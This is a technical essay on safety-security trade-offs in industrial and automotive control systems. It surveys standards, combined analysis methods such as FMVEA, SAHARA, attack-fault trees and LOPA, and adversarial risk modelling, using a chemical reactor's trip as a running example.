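Either the person inside the cockpit or the person outside must have final control of the door. A malicious pilot can keep everyone else out if control rests inside, but letting the person outside override the lock would also admit a hijacker who has the code. The lock cannot detect which person is the attacker. Requiring two crew members in the cockpit at all times makes it harder for a pilot to act alone, but also gives more people access to the controls.

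In this crash, a defence against outside attackers arguably helped an inside attacker, so it is not a simple example of security defeating safety. The keypad provided for accidents such as pilots losing consciousness, but the co-pilot acted deliberately. Karanikas finds it strange that the crash was investigated as a safety event, because he considers the intention behind an outcome a valid way to tell security events from safety events.

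### Fast patching and re-approval

When a manufacturer announces a vulnerability in the trip's computer, attackers learn about it too, so the security team wants to install the patch within days. The safety team wants to analyse and retest the changed program first, because a patch can introduce a systematic fault and the existing approval applies to the old version. The vulnerability stays open during testing, but skipping tests to shorten the delay increases the chance of a new fault.

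Installation can also reduce safety. Suppose a technician patches the single-channel trip once a month and bypasses it for four hours each time while the reactor keeps running. The trip is then unavailable for 48 hours a year, which adds

48/8,760 ≈ 0.0055

to its average probability of failure on demand. The risk analysis allowed 0.005 in total. Shutting the reactor down for each patch would avoid this but cost production.

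A book from the German technical publisher VDE Verlag says the plant's owner is responsible for installing patches in a way that suits operating conditions. The part of IEC 62443 for plant owners, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024), recommends compensating controls when software is unsupported or patches are unavailable. Such controls could also protect the trip during retesting. The company could disconnect the laptop, lock the programming port, and try the patch on a spare trip computer before installing it at the next planned shutdown.

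Designers can reduce the conflict further by putting the network functions, which probably need most of the patches, on a separate device from the trip program. The company can then update that device quickly, but it still has to check the connection between the two devices, because a blocked connection disabled the pipeline's shutdown.

### Encryption and control deadlines

Suppose the trip receives temperature readings over the plant network. The security team wants to protect the readings with cryptography, which adds a delay, but the safety team needs each reading before a deadline. Whether these requirements conflict depends on how fast the process changes. If the reactor heats up by 6 °C a minute, its temperature rises by 0.005 °C during a 50-millisecond delay. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in the same time, which could matter in emergency braking.

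Designers often do not need encryption, because messages such as the trip's temperature reading do not have to be kept secret. An authentication code, like the one for the car's braking message, is enough. Faster processors also reduce the delay, and wiring a sensor directly to the trip avoids the network.

It is harder to decide what the trip should do when a message fails the check. If it shuts the feed at once, an intruder can stop production by corrupting a single message. If it ignores bad messages indefinitely, an intruder can stop it from getting valid readings. A compromise is to use the last valid reading for two seconds and then shut the feed. This adds little risk here because the reactor warms by only 0.2 °C in that time, but it would not work for a process that can become dangerous in half a second.

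### Remote diagnostics and entry points

The trip's manufacturer may offer to monitor it remotely. The manufacturer's specialists could notice a drifting sensor months before the yearly test. If monitoring found half the dangerous failures that would otherwise stay hidden, and staff repaired them promptly, λ would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. The average failure probability would be about 0.0044 instead of 0.0088, the same improvement as testing twice as often.

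The security team would prefer to have no connection, because it gives attackers another entry point and its security depends on that of the manufacturer's own computers. The safety team can calculate what it would lose without the connection, but the security team has no comparable figure for what the company would gain from removing it. This puts the security team at a disadvantage in the discussion.

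A one-way link resolves most of this conflict because it lets readings leave the plant but physically cannot carry commands back. The manufacturer can report a drifting sensor by telephone, and a local engineer can replace it, but the company gives up remote repair. If it needs remote repair too, it can keep a two-way connection closed until someone at the plant approves a particular session. IEC 62443-3-3 includes this approval as an enhancement for access through untrusted networks.

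### Added redundancy and added attack surface

A second channel makes the trip much less likely to fail by accident, but it also adds a computer for intruders to attack. This helps an intruder who wants to halt production, because taking over either channel is enough to stop the feed. To make the vessel burst, an intruder has to disable both.

Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of taking over each channel, independently of the others. The probabilities are then as follows.

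| Trip design | Intruder can halt production | Intruder can disable the trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two channels, either can stop the feed | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Three channels, majority vote | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Majority voting protects against both aims because no single channel can stop the feed or prevent the others from doing so. But the figures are based on independent channels, which is unrealistic when the channels are identical and share a laptop. An intruder who takes over the laptop controls all of them, and every figure in the table returns to about 0.1. Using different makes of equipment with separate laptops restores some of the benefit, but the security team then has to track vulnerabilities and patches for two or three products instead of one.

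Extra security equipment can cause a similar problem for safety. A firewall between the sensor and the trip is one more device that can fail and block a reading. *Are safety and security in industrial systems antagonistic or complementary issues?* lists the accumulation of barriers among the situations where safety and security objectives have clashed, along with false alarms, more complex operating procedures, and active security measures. At the reactor, an active measure might be software that automatically disconnects any computer that behaves suspiciously. After a false alarm, it could disconnect the control computer from the cooling valve.

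### Three rules for settling conflicts

Some conflicts remain after designers have done what they can. IEC TR 63069 leaves these to a trade-off analysis alongside its higher-level risk assessment. This suits decisions such as how long to retest a patch, which depend on the plant and the vulnerability. The weakness is again that analysts have no figure for how often attacks will occur.

IEC 62443-3-3 has a firmer rule protecting essential functions. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), the Indian edition of the standard, security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential services and functions, including emergency procedures. A temporary loss of a non-essential function may be acceptable. The company identifies the essential functions in its risk assessment. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the international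 edition, lists support of essential functions as a constraint common to control-system security, alongside compensating countermeasures and least privilege (giving users only the access they need).

At the reactor, the trip and the manual shut-off are clearly essential, while the production figures and the manufacturer's remote support probably are not. The rule therefore prohibits a login that could delay the shut-off, but it allows the company to cut the office connection during an attack. The rule is less helpful when two essential functions conflict. The standard's security goals include keeping the plant operating as well as protecting it, so a company might classify both production and the trip as essential, and the rule would then not put the trip ahead of production.

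The corresponding rule for individual components may change in Europe. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to IEC 62443-4-2 from the Greek standards body ELOT, modifies the clause on essential functions and deletes the clause on least privilege.

Nuclear power has a standard specifically for coordinating safety and security, IEC 62859, which the IEC published in 2016 and amended in 2019. Unlike TR 63069, it sets requirements. It aims to integrate cybersecurity into control systems "fundamentally tailored for safety", avoid conflicts between the two, and make use of synergies.

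The European draft of IEC 62859, *Nuclear power plants* (IEC, 2020), covers topics that match the conflicts at the reactor quite closely. One part covers the overall architecture, including security zones, separation, and common-cause failures. Another covers individual systems, including access to control-room screens, software modification, cryptography, and availability. A third covers organisation, including coordination between safety and security staff during operation and the plant's management of emergencies.

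This approach requires designers to consider access to the control-room screens while they are still designing the system, rather than after it is in use. It also fits security into an architecture built for safety, which seems reasonable for a nuclear plant, where the safety architecture usually comes first. However, the standard leaves out physical security and room access control. It would cover the login on the operator's screen but not the lock on the control-room door, even though relaxing one may require strengthening the other.

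### Whether safety should always come first

A company that always gives safety priority, to avoid these judgements, can leave the safety function itself open to attack. For example, the safety team might reject a login on the trip's programming port because it could delay an urgent repair, postpone a patch until the next overhaul because it could introduce a fault, and keep the shared laptop because a familiar tool reduces mistakes. Each decision puts safety first, but together they would let an intruder switch off the trip using an old, published method of attack.

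Security measures that ignore availability can lead to the same result. *Safety of machinery* notes that an attack on a safety function can affect a machine's availability and lead someone to bypass the function. If an intruder makes the reactor's trip shut the feed every afternoon, the staff may eventually disconnect the trip. A fixed priority that treats nuisance shutdowns as only a production problem would miss this danger.

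Defenders of the priority can reply that it should apply to the outcome rather than to the safety team's requirements. On this view, the aim is to keep the vessel from bursting, whatever the cause. A login on the programming port then counts as a safety measure, and the company must weigh the risk of a delayed repair against the risk of sabotage. Karanikas describes a related practice called "security for safety", in which a company with limited resources first pays for the security controls that prevent the most severe safety consequences. At the reactor, the company would protect the trip's program before the recipe.

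This reply seems right, but it makes the fixed priority much less attractive, because the rule no longer settles a dispute by itself. Both teams can claim to be defending safety, and comparing their claims again requires some judgement about how likely an attack is. The priority is still useful for deciding how to implement a measure. If the login would delay a repair, the company can look for another way to protect the port, such as a locked cabinet, before leaving the port open.

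## Adding attacks to failure tables and fault trees

A company can weigh a delayed repair against sabotage more easily if both appear in the same analysis. Most co-analysis methods add attacks to a failure table or fault tree, which safety engineers already use. Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos (2020) cover 68 methods in *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*. They also found that one earlier review of 33 methods shared only seven with the other reviews they examined, so researchers in this field may often have been unaware of each other's work.

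### Failure tables with attackers in them

The US Department of Defense developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1950s for military equipment. Engineers make a table of a system's components, the ways each can fail, the effects, and how severe and frequent these are. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues extend the method to "failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis", or FMVEA. In the added rows, a vulnerability replaces the failure cause and a "threat mode" replaces the failure mode. A vulnerability has no effect unless someone exploits it, so the analysts also name that person, called the threat agent.

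The threat modes come from STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing (posing as someone or something else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The worked example is a factory stand for testing engines, whose measuring devices receive their settings from an operator's screen. One row of the table follows.

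| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Measuring device |
| Vulnerability | Nothing verifies the device's identity, so someone with physical access can intercept its messages |
| Threat mode | Attacker poses as the measuring device |
| Threat effect | Attacker intercepts a change of settings |
| System effect | Unreliable and potentially unsafe |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| System susceptibility | 4 |
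| Threat properties | Insider 4, hacker 3 |
| Attack probability | Insider 8, hacker 7 |

The attack is severe because it could destroy the engine and the stand. The stand can tilt an engine to test its lubrication in curves. If the attacker confirms the new settings to the operator but never passes them on, one device may run the wrong measuring cycle during the tilt.

The attack probability is the sum of four ratings from 1 to 3. Two are for the attacker's motivation and capabilities. The insider has high motivation (3) and low capabilities (1), while the hacker has little interest in this target (1) and medium capabilities (2). The other two are for how easily an attacker can reach the system and how standard its components are, and both are 2 here. A highly skilled stranger with little interest in the target would score the same as the insider, although the company would need different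 defences against each.

Schmittner and colleagues warn that they have not calibrated this scale against failure probabilities, so analysts cannot compare an 8 in a threat row with a failure rate in the row above it. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) describes a last step in which analysts multiply severity by probability. Braband's objection to multiplying ordinal ratings also applies to this multiplication.

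FMVEA is also limited to single causes, so it can miss multi-stage attacks. In another row of the same table, for example, an attacker who imitates a mobile-phone base station can intercept the login for the measuring device. The attack probability is 9 for an insider and 8 for a hacker, higher than in the row above, but the severity is "insignificant" because a stolen login damages nothing immediately. Schmittner and colleagues note that the theft could be the first step of a further attack, but the table has no column for a second step.

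*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) extends the car industry's HARA instead of an FMEA. In Chockalingam and colleagues' summary, the team first carries out an ordinary HARA and then lists threats with STRIDE. It rates each threat by the resources (R) and know-how (K) an attacker needs and by the threat's criticality (T). These three ratings determine a security level (SecL), which is unrelated to the SL in IEC 62443. If T is above 2, the threat may violate a safety goal, and the team passes it on to the safety analysis. A row for the forged braking message might look like this.

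| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| STRIDE category | Spoofing |
| Threat | Attacker sends a false command for full braking |
| R | Low: a computer and a mobile connection |
| K | High: expert knowledge of the car's network |
| T | Above 2: the collision could kill someone |
| SecL | Medium |
| Passed to safety analysis | Yes, under the goal "the car must not brake fully without an obstacle" |

The decision to involve the safety team depends only on T, which seems sensible because an attack that needs an expert today may need only a downloaded program next year. But SAHARA starts from the HARA and inherits its lower ratings for hazards in rare situations. A forged message to the parking aid on a level crossing would also have a T above 2, but the HARA rated the safety goal it threatens ASIL A because the situation is so rare. The summarised steps include no rule for raising that rating.

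Chockalingam and colleagues compare seven methods, only one of which covers risk evaluation, the stage at which a company compares a risk with its criteria and decides what to do. FMVEA and SAHARA cover only earlier stages.

### Fault trees, attack trees and a locked door

Trees can show combinations of causes, which a table with one cause per row cannot. A fault tree has an accident at the top and basic events, such as a stuck valve, at the bottom, connected by gates. With an AND gate, everything below it must happen, while with an OR gate, one event is enough. Attack trees, which security specialists took up in the 1990s, use the same gates, with the attacker's goal at the top and single attack steps at the bottom.

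Kolb and colleagues use the same small example for most of the methods they survey. The example is a building with only one door, which raises the same conflict between fire escape and burglary as the reactor's control-room door. Their fault tree has an OR gate at the top, because the building fails to protect its occupants if they are locked in during a fire or if the lock fails. The first case needs an AND gate over "fire" and "door locked".

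Engineers analyse such a tree by finding its minimal cut sets, the combinations of basic events that cause the top event, with no unnecessary events. Here they are {fire, door locked} and {lock fails}. The second contains a single event, so the lock deserves attention first. The fault tree doesn't include a burglar, so the analysts need an attack tree, which they can join to the fault tree in several ways.

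### Three ways to merge the trees

The simplest way is to attach attack trees to the leaves of the fault tree. The leaf "lock fails" becomes an OR gate whose inputs are wear and an attack tree. A burglar might force the lock or, in an example from Kolb and colleagues, set off the fire alarm so that the door releases. The merged tree then has a cut set whose only event is a false alarm. This is useful to know because the safety engineers who specified the automatic release may have thought of it only as a protection.

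This kind of tree can show an attack causing a failure, but not a failure helping an attack, such as a real fire that opens the door for a thief. It also treats the accident as the attacker's final goal, whereas many attackers cause a failure as a step towards another goal. Analysts have to judge whether anybody wants the top event at all. The basic tree also has no NOT gate, so it cannot show that a lock causes one problem when closed and another when open. Kolb and colleagues think the gate would be easy to add.

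Attack-fault trees can mix failures and attack steps at any level. They also have gates that specify order. For example, a sequential AND gate can show that a burglar must disable the alarm before forcing the door. Analysts can describe the attacker's resources and skills, and calculate the time, cost and likelihood of an attack.

Suppose a burglar can try forcing a door with a €20 crowbar, which works one time in ten, or picking the lock with €500 tools, which works one time in two. Analysts can rule out a third method that costs €600 and works two times in five, because lock-picking is cheaper and works more often. They call the remaining options the Pareto frontier and use it to see how well a better lock protects against burglars with different budgets. They still have to estimate the costs and probabilities and decide which burglar to plan for. Modelling the lock is also awkward because,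 without a NOT gate, analysts have to represent "locked" and "unlocked" as two separate events and adjust their probabilities so that one excludes the other.

Boolean-driven Markov processes (BDMPs) attach a small multi-state model to each leaf of the tree. A component can be working or failed, and moves between these states at a failure rate and a repair rate. An attack step can be idle, active or successful. Triggers connect different parts of the tree, so the burglar's attempts on the door become active only once the attack has begun. The lock can be a single model with two states, each of which makes a different event possible.

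This adds time to the analysis. If picking the lock takes 20 minutes on average, with the exponential distribution that BDMPs normally use, and a guard passes after 10 minutes, the burglar succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.39.

A lock that takes an hour on average to open reduces this to about 0.15. Analysts can also list the most probable sequences of events. However, the exponential distribution implies that a burglar who has worked on the lock for half an hour is no closer to opening it than one who has just started. That assumption is reasonable for components that fail at random, but doubtful for a person who is learning how the lock works.

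All three methods usually lead to a single top event. To see why this matters in the door example, suppose the yearly probability of a fire with somebody inside is 0.001 and that of a burglar trying the door is 0.02. The burglar always succeeds if the door is unlocked, and one time in ten if it is locked.

| Yearly probability | Door always locked | Door always unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody trapped in a fire | 0.001 | 0 |
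| Burglary | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Either (single top event) | 0.003 | 0.02 |

Locking the door is almost seven times better when judged by the single top event. But in one in three of the remaining events, a person is trapped in a fire, and the calculation gives this the same weight as the theft of a television. Kolb and colleagues suggest giving the tree two top events, one for safety and one for security. The company can then see the trade-off, but still has to decide how many burglaries it would accept to avoid trapping one person.

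The figures also assume that the burglar doesn't watch the building. If the owner locks the door half the time, the tree gives a burglary probability of 0.011, the average of the two columns. But if the burglar comes back when the door is unlocked, the probability stays at 0.02.

### How an OR gate combines failures and attacks

Fault trees and attack trees draw the OR gate the same way but often calculate it differently. Suppose an intruder who tries to disable the reactor's trip could succeed through the infected laptop with probability 0.3, or through the programming port with probability 0.2. If these were two independent failures, the probability that at least one happened would be

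0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44.

Kolb and colleagues explain that the gate in an attack tree usually takes the largest value, which is 0.3 here. This is because a sensible attacker picks the best route. For failures, each additional bearing adds to the total, since every bearing has its own chance of seizing.

The choice of rule affects what the company should fix. If the company halves the success rate at the programming port to 0.1, the failure formula's result drops to 0.37, but an attacker who would have used the laptop anyway still succeeds with probability 0.3. If it closes the laptop route completely, both rules give 0.2, because the attacker moves to the port.

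Taking the maximum can also be wrong. If the attempts are independent, an intruder who can try the laptop, fail unnoticed and then try the port has up to a 0.44 chance of success. The maximum suits an attacker who gets one attempt, and the failure formula suits one who can try everything. The drawing doesn't show which attacker the analysts assumed, so they need to write it down.

A gate in a merged tree may have both failures and attacks below it. It seems reasonable to calculate the attacker's probability of success first and then combine it with the failure probabilities using the ordinary formula. The result applies only during an attack, and the tree does not show how often the system is under attack. With the trip's failure probability of 0.0088 and an attacker who picks the better route, the result is about 0.31.

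Another option is to keep failure probabilities and attack ratings separate. Steiner's doctoral thesis extends component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree, to show how vulnerabilities affect safety. In the version that Chockalingam and colleagues describe, a minimal cut set made up of failures gets a probability, one made up of attack steps gets a rating, and a mixed one gets both. For example, a drifting sensor combined with an intruder who silences the alarm might get (0.01, medium). This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide whether (0.01, low) is worse than (0.001, high).

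### The survey of fourteen formalisms

Kolb and colleagues examined how well such models capture the interaction between safety and security. They searched the literature up to 2020, found 4,997 publications that mentioned both words, and narrowed these down to model-based approaches. They included a paper if at least two of three independent reviewers agreed. This left fourteen formalisms (notations with defined rules). The survey excludes FMVEA and SAHARA because they are text-based.

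The survey compares fourteen formalisms by what they can express, which analyses they support, and how large their published examples are. It also checks whether each can express the four relations between safety and security requirements, such as antagonism. Seven of the fourteen combine fault trees and attack trees. Only five can express all four relations: attack-fault trees, BDMPs, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another), and two languages for logical proof, Alloy and Event-B.

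None of the fourteen has its own construct for the interaction between safety and security, so they rely on ordinary parts such as NOT gates and states. They also introduce no new measure of the interaction, which seems the more serious gap. A NOT gate can show that a locked door helps against burglars but harms people in a fire, so a special symbol would probably add little. A measure of how much safety the company gives up for a given gain in security would help it choose. The Pareto frontiers of attack-fault trees compare the attacker's options with one another, not fires with burglaries.

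The logical languages handle the door differently. In Event-B, Kolb and colleagues required the door to be open whenever there is a fire and closed whenever there is a burglary. The two rules are compatible only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time. They call this assumption unrealistic. A burglar could, for example, start the fire. A probability calculation would probably have hidden this case by treating it as a coincidence of two rare events. Event-B reveals the contradiction but doesn't calculate probabilities, so it can't show how much the contradiction matters.

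The published examples were small. The largest attack-fault tree had 24 gates and the BDMP for a pipeline had 19, while safety and security each have many large case studies of their own. So it was unclear whether the methods would work on a real plant, where drawing the whole tree by hand would be impractical.

### Tools that build the trees

Newer tools generate much of the tree automatically. Fockel, Schubert and colleagues developed one at the research institute Fraunhofer IEM and the carmaker BMW, and describe it in *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*. Systems engineers describe the software components and the messages they must exchange, safety engineers mark hazards on this description, and security engineers mark threats. The tool then generates component fault trees and finds the minimal cut sets. Because it works from the design documents,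 the safety and security teams can repeat the analysis whenever the design changes.

Their example is a system that may drive a car only on motorways. It determines the car's position by satellite and by matching road markings and signs to a map, then checks that the two positions agree. The generated tree is accurate only if the assumption behind each of the tool's rules holds. Here, the tool turns the check into an AND gate, which assumes that a wrong position gets through only if both sources are wrong. That is reasonable for random errors. But an attacker who falsifies the satellite position by only a few metres might pass the check without tampering with the other source, and a few metres can separate a motorway lane from an exit.

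*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, a toolchain that rebuilds attack-fault trees while a system is running. It is meant for self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration in operation. The test system is a drone whose main hazard is flying into a person.

A safety expert first writes the fault tree by hand and marks the events that an attack could also cause, such as lost messages. SAFT-GT then examines the running software, records which programs exchange messages and which software libraries they use, and looks up the libraries in a public database of known vulnerabilities. It generates an attack tree for each vulnerable library it can match. Prepared fragments connect a general event like "messages get lost" to a specific flaw in a library. The program Storm calculates the mean time until the hazard occurs,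 and the drone's planning software can use the result to choose a safer configuration.

The trees are far larger than those in the survey. The hand-written tree for injuring a person had 9 gates, and the merged tree had 814. SAFT-GT found 77 vulnerabilities relevant to the hazards. A full run took about 15 minutes, mostly for searching the database and listing the libraries. Calculating the result took less than four seconds. Size no longer seems to be the main obstacle. However, Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that a text search inflated the trees with probable false matches, which they kept to test the tool on large models.

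The numbers in the trees are a weaker point. SAFT-GT takes a published score for the probability that somebody will exploit a vulnerability and converts it into a constant rate that reaches this score after 30 days. With a score of 1%, the rate is

−ln(1 − 0.01)/30 ≈ 0.000335 per day,

or one successful attack in about eight years. One of the generated attack trees contained 18 vulnerabilities. SAFT-GT converts its trees into fault trees for the calculation, so an OR gate adds up the rates. If all 18 had a score of 1%, the mean time would fall to about five and a half months. That would be right if 18 independent attackers were each working on one flaw, but not if one attacker needed only the easiest.

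Pekaric and colleagues advise against reading the mean time as an absolute prediction and use it only to compare configurations of the same system. This helps with errors that affect every configuration equally, but the OR gate can distort comparisons too. Removing nine of the 18 flaws would double the calculated time but might make almost no difference to an attacker who can use any of the other nine. Failure rates also need care, because the published example reuses the rotor's failure probability of 0.7 as a failure rate. This is presumably a placeholder, since at 0.7 per second a rotor would last about a second and a half.

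The expert evaluation was a two-hour workshop with seven researchers, some of whom had also worked as industry consultants. Six of the seven rated the overall approach as relevant or very relevant. Only one rated its applicability positively, and the other six were neutral. They answered the applicability question before the presentation on how the trees are combined. When asked later about the relevance of combining them, five were neutral. The paper's summary says the study confirms the tool's practical applicability, which is a generous reading of these answers.

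Pekaric and colleagues are more careful when they discuss limits. They do not generalise from seven people, who had a stronger background in safety than in security and had only seen presentations of the tool. They also note that their formula assumes a constant rate, although exploitation scores can rise and fall, for instance when a patch appears. The automatic search finds only published vulnerabilities, so an expert would have to add any others by hand.

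One participant pointed out that a system that can change substantially during operation gives attackers new ways to influence it. SAFT-GT may add another, because the drone's planning software relies on the risk it calculates. An attacker who could falsify that figure might make the drone abandon a mission or stay in a dangerous configuration. Pekaric and colleagues leave attacks on the adaptation mechanism to future work.

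## Why attack likelihood does not behave like a failure rate

SAFT-GT gives each attack a constant rate, as if attacks occurred like bearing failures. Engineers are tempted to do the same when they add attacks to a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the multiplication that set the target for the reactor's trip. LOPA starts from the yearly frequency of an initiating event, such as a loss of cooling. According to *LOPA*, a short introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the inputs are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a team considers one cause-consequence pair at a time.

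### The reactor's layers with and without an attack

Rounded to powers of ten, the reactor loses cooling 0.1 times a year. The alarm and its operator fail with probability 0.1, the trip with probability 0.01 and the relief valve with probability 0.01. The vessel therefore bursts about

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ times a year,

which is just what the company tolerates. The rounding helps a little, because the unrounded figures (0.2 for the cooling and 0.0088 for the trip) give 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

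Now suppose an intruder uses the maintenance laptop to close the cooling valve, silence the alarm and switch off the trip, and that this happens once in a thousand years. That frequency is purely illustrative, and nothing known about the plant favours it over one ten times higher or lower. Only the relief valve remains, so the attack adds

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ bursts a year,

ten times the accidental figure. The attack is a hundred times rarer than a loss of cooling, but it gets past two layers that together stop 999 accidents in 1,000.

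If the trip failed a tenth as often, the accidental figure would drop to 10⁻⁷, but the total would only fall from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. The same improvement in the relief valve would cut the total to a tenth.

### What LOPA assumes about causes

LOPA assumes that the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) explains that the method's rules guard against dependent failures, and *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault trees where engineers cannot ignore a dependency. The shared laptop breaks this assumption. The team can fix this fairly easily by entering the attack as a separate initiating event and counting only the relief valve against it, as in the calculation above, but it still has to find every route that connects the layers.

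The frequencies also have to be reasonably stable. Guidance helps LOPA teams choose values for initiating events and protections, but Cusimano and Gale pointed out that there is no comparable database for attacks. Even a good average could mislead. If attackers strike one plant a year among a thousand, the average frequency is 10⁻³ per plant per year, but ten plants that somebody wants to disrupt might each face a frequency of 0.1 per year, and the other 990 almost none.

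In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed a government assessment of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents. The committee believed that a first attack would change all the assumptions and parameter values, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. It recommended dropping the stage that estimated how often terrorists start an attack. Models that keep an attack frequency need strong assumptions. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for estimating how often cyber incidents occur, treats each attempt as unrelated to earlier ones to keep the analysis feasible, so it does not fit an intruder who learns from a failed attempt on the office network.

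LOPA's third assumption is that causes do not respond to defences. This is the hardest to repair, because intruders, unlike worn pumps, adapt to defences. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that if an attacker's best response to the defences triggers an event, quantities that the analysis treated as fixed by nature become the attacker's choices. By the same reasoning, a rational attacker targets whatever many systems share. At the reactor this is the laptop, which an analyst thinking only of accidents would treat as a passive weakness.

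### An attacker who studies the defences

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises a formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. The reactor's attack calculation has the same form, with 10⁻³ as the threat and 0.01 as the vulnerability. One of Cox's objections is that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. If attackers tend to strike when a target is weakest, multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability underestimates the probability of a successful attack.

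In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that a defender's estimate of an attack's probability can change that probability. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. The attacker chooses the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen. Another attacker might try whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

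Both examples require the attacker to know the results of the analysis, which a company can try to keep secret, but the main example does not. In it, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, such as an attack on port A or one on port B. The attack on port A has a 30% chance of success, and the attack on port B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which reduces the deaths at either to 200,000.

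The attacker should choose B on these figures, so a conventional analyst would recommend defending B heavily. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work, in which case Brown and Cox's figures imply the following expected deaths.

| What the attacker can find out first | B defended heavily | Both defended lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
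| Whether an attack on B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can investigate only B, there is a 0.6 probability that the attack on B will work. It would kill 100,000 people despite the heavy defence, which contributes 60,000 expected deaths. If the attack on B will not work, the attacker tries A instead and has a 0.3 probability of success. A successful attack on A kills 1,000,000 people because A is undefended, so this adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 120,000 expected deaths.

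The defender may not know which row applies. In that case, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here, that is the light defence of both ports. They acknowledge that the conventional recommendation is right if the attacker learns little from research, so the example does not show that every estimate of an attacker's behaviour is useless.

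They also conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both ports, because the attacker then sometimes calls off the attack. This seems to be a mistake. The attacker gives up 28% of the time, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who learns nothing.

Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox invent the following success figures for two types of attack.

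| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

A defender who has only the top row would strengthen the defences against type A. If this diverted attackers to type B, their success rate would roughly double, because type B works better for both groups. Type A looks more dangerous only because the skilled attackers have mostly used it. They may have preferred it, despite its lower success rate for them, because type B attacks cost more or need rare opportunities, but the example doesn't include a reason. It shows that a success rate from past intrusions need not predict what happens after a company changes its defences.

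Brown and Cox were criticising a 2010 paper by Ezell and colleagues, which had claimed that conditioning a probability on current knowledge works the same way for terrorism as for engineered systems. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that nobody had shown the product formula to do better than chance. They also cited research by Philip Tetlock in which, on their reading, experts predicted political events slightly less well than random guesses. Forecasting political events is quite different from forecasting attacks on chemical plants, so Tetlock's research is only weak evidence about a cyber PHA workshop.

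The National Research Council committee wanted the analysis to produce the probability that an adversary chooses a particular attack, rather than take it as an input. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose assessment the committee had criticised, found most of the committee's conclusions actionable and technically supported. At the reactor, the figure of 10⁻³ would have to come from a model of what intruders want and can see, but LOPA has no place for such a model.

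### Cyber LOPA

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) keeps the attack probabilities as inputs and concentrates on the dependence between the control system and the safety system. It first shows that LOPA's basic formula, in which expected accidents equal initiating events times the probability that all the layers fail, does not require events to arrive at random. The formula does require that probability to be the same for every event, which is doubtful if intruders choose when to attack.

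In their model an attacker can reach the safety system directly, with probability *a*. Alternatively, the attacker can take over the control system and then cross the data link between the two, with probability *b* for the crossing. If the tolerated frequency of the accident is *T*, the safety system's own probability of physical failure must not exceed

[*T* − γ₁*a* − γ₂*b*(1 − *a*)] / [(γ₃ − γ₂*b*)(1 − *a*)].

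The three γ terms combine the frequencies of the initiating events, the failure probabilities of the other layers and the chance of an attack on the control system. Increasing *a* or *b* lowers the limit, so a less secure trip must be physically more reliable.

The case study is a simulated chemical reactor connected to real control equipment at Qatar University. It covers overflow rather than overheating, and *T* is one accident in a million years. With the case study's figures, the limit becomes

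[1 − 148.68*a* − 7.6*b*(1 − *a*)] / [(117 − 7.6*b*)(1 − *a*)].

Classical LOPA, which ignores attacks, requires the safety system to reduce risk by a factor of 113. With a perfectly secure safety system, the factor is 117, because an attacker can still disable the control system. With *a* = 0.003 and *b* = 0.0426, which Tantawy and colleagues chose as a reasonable design target, the factor is about 500. Both 113 and 500 fall within SIL 2, so a company that checked only the SIL would miss the difference.

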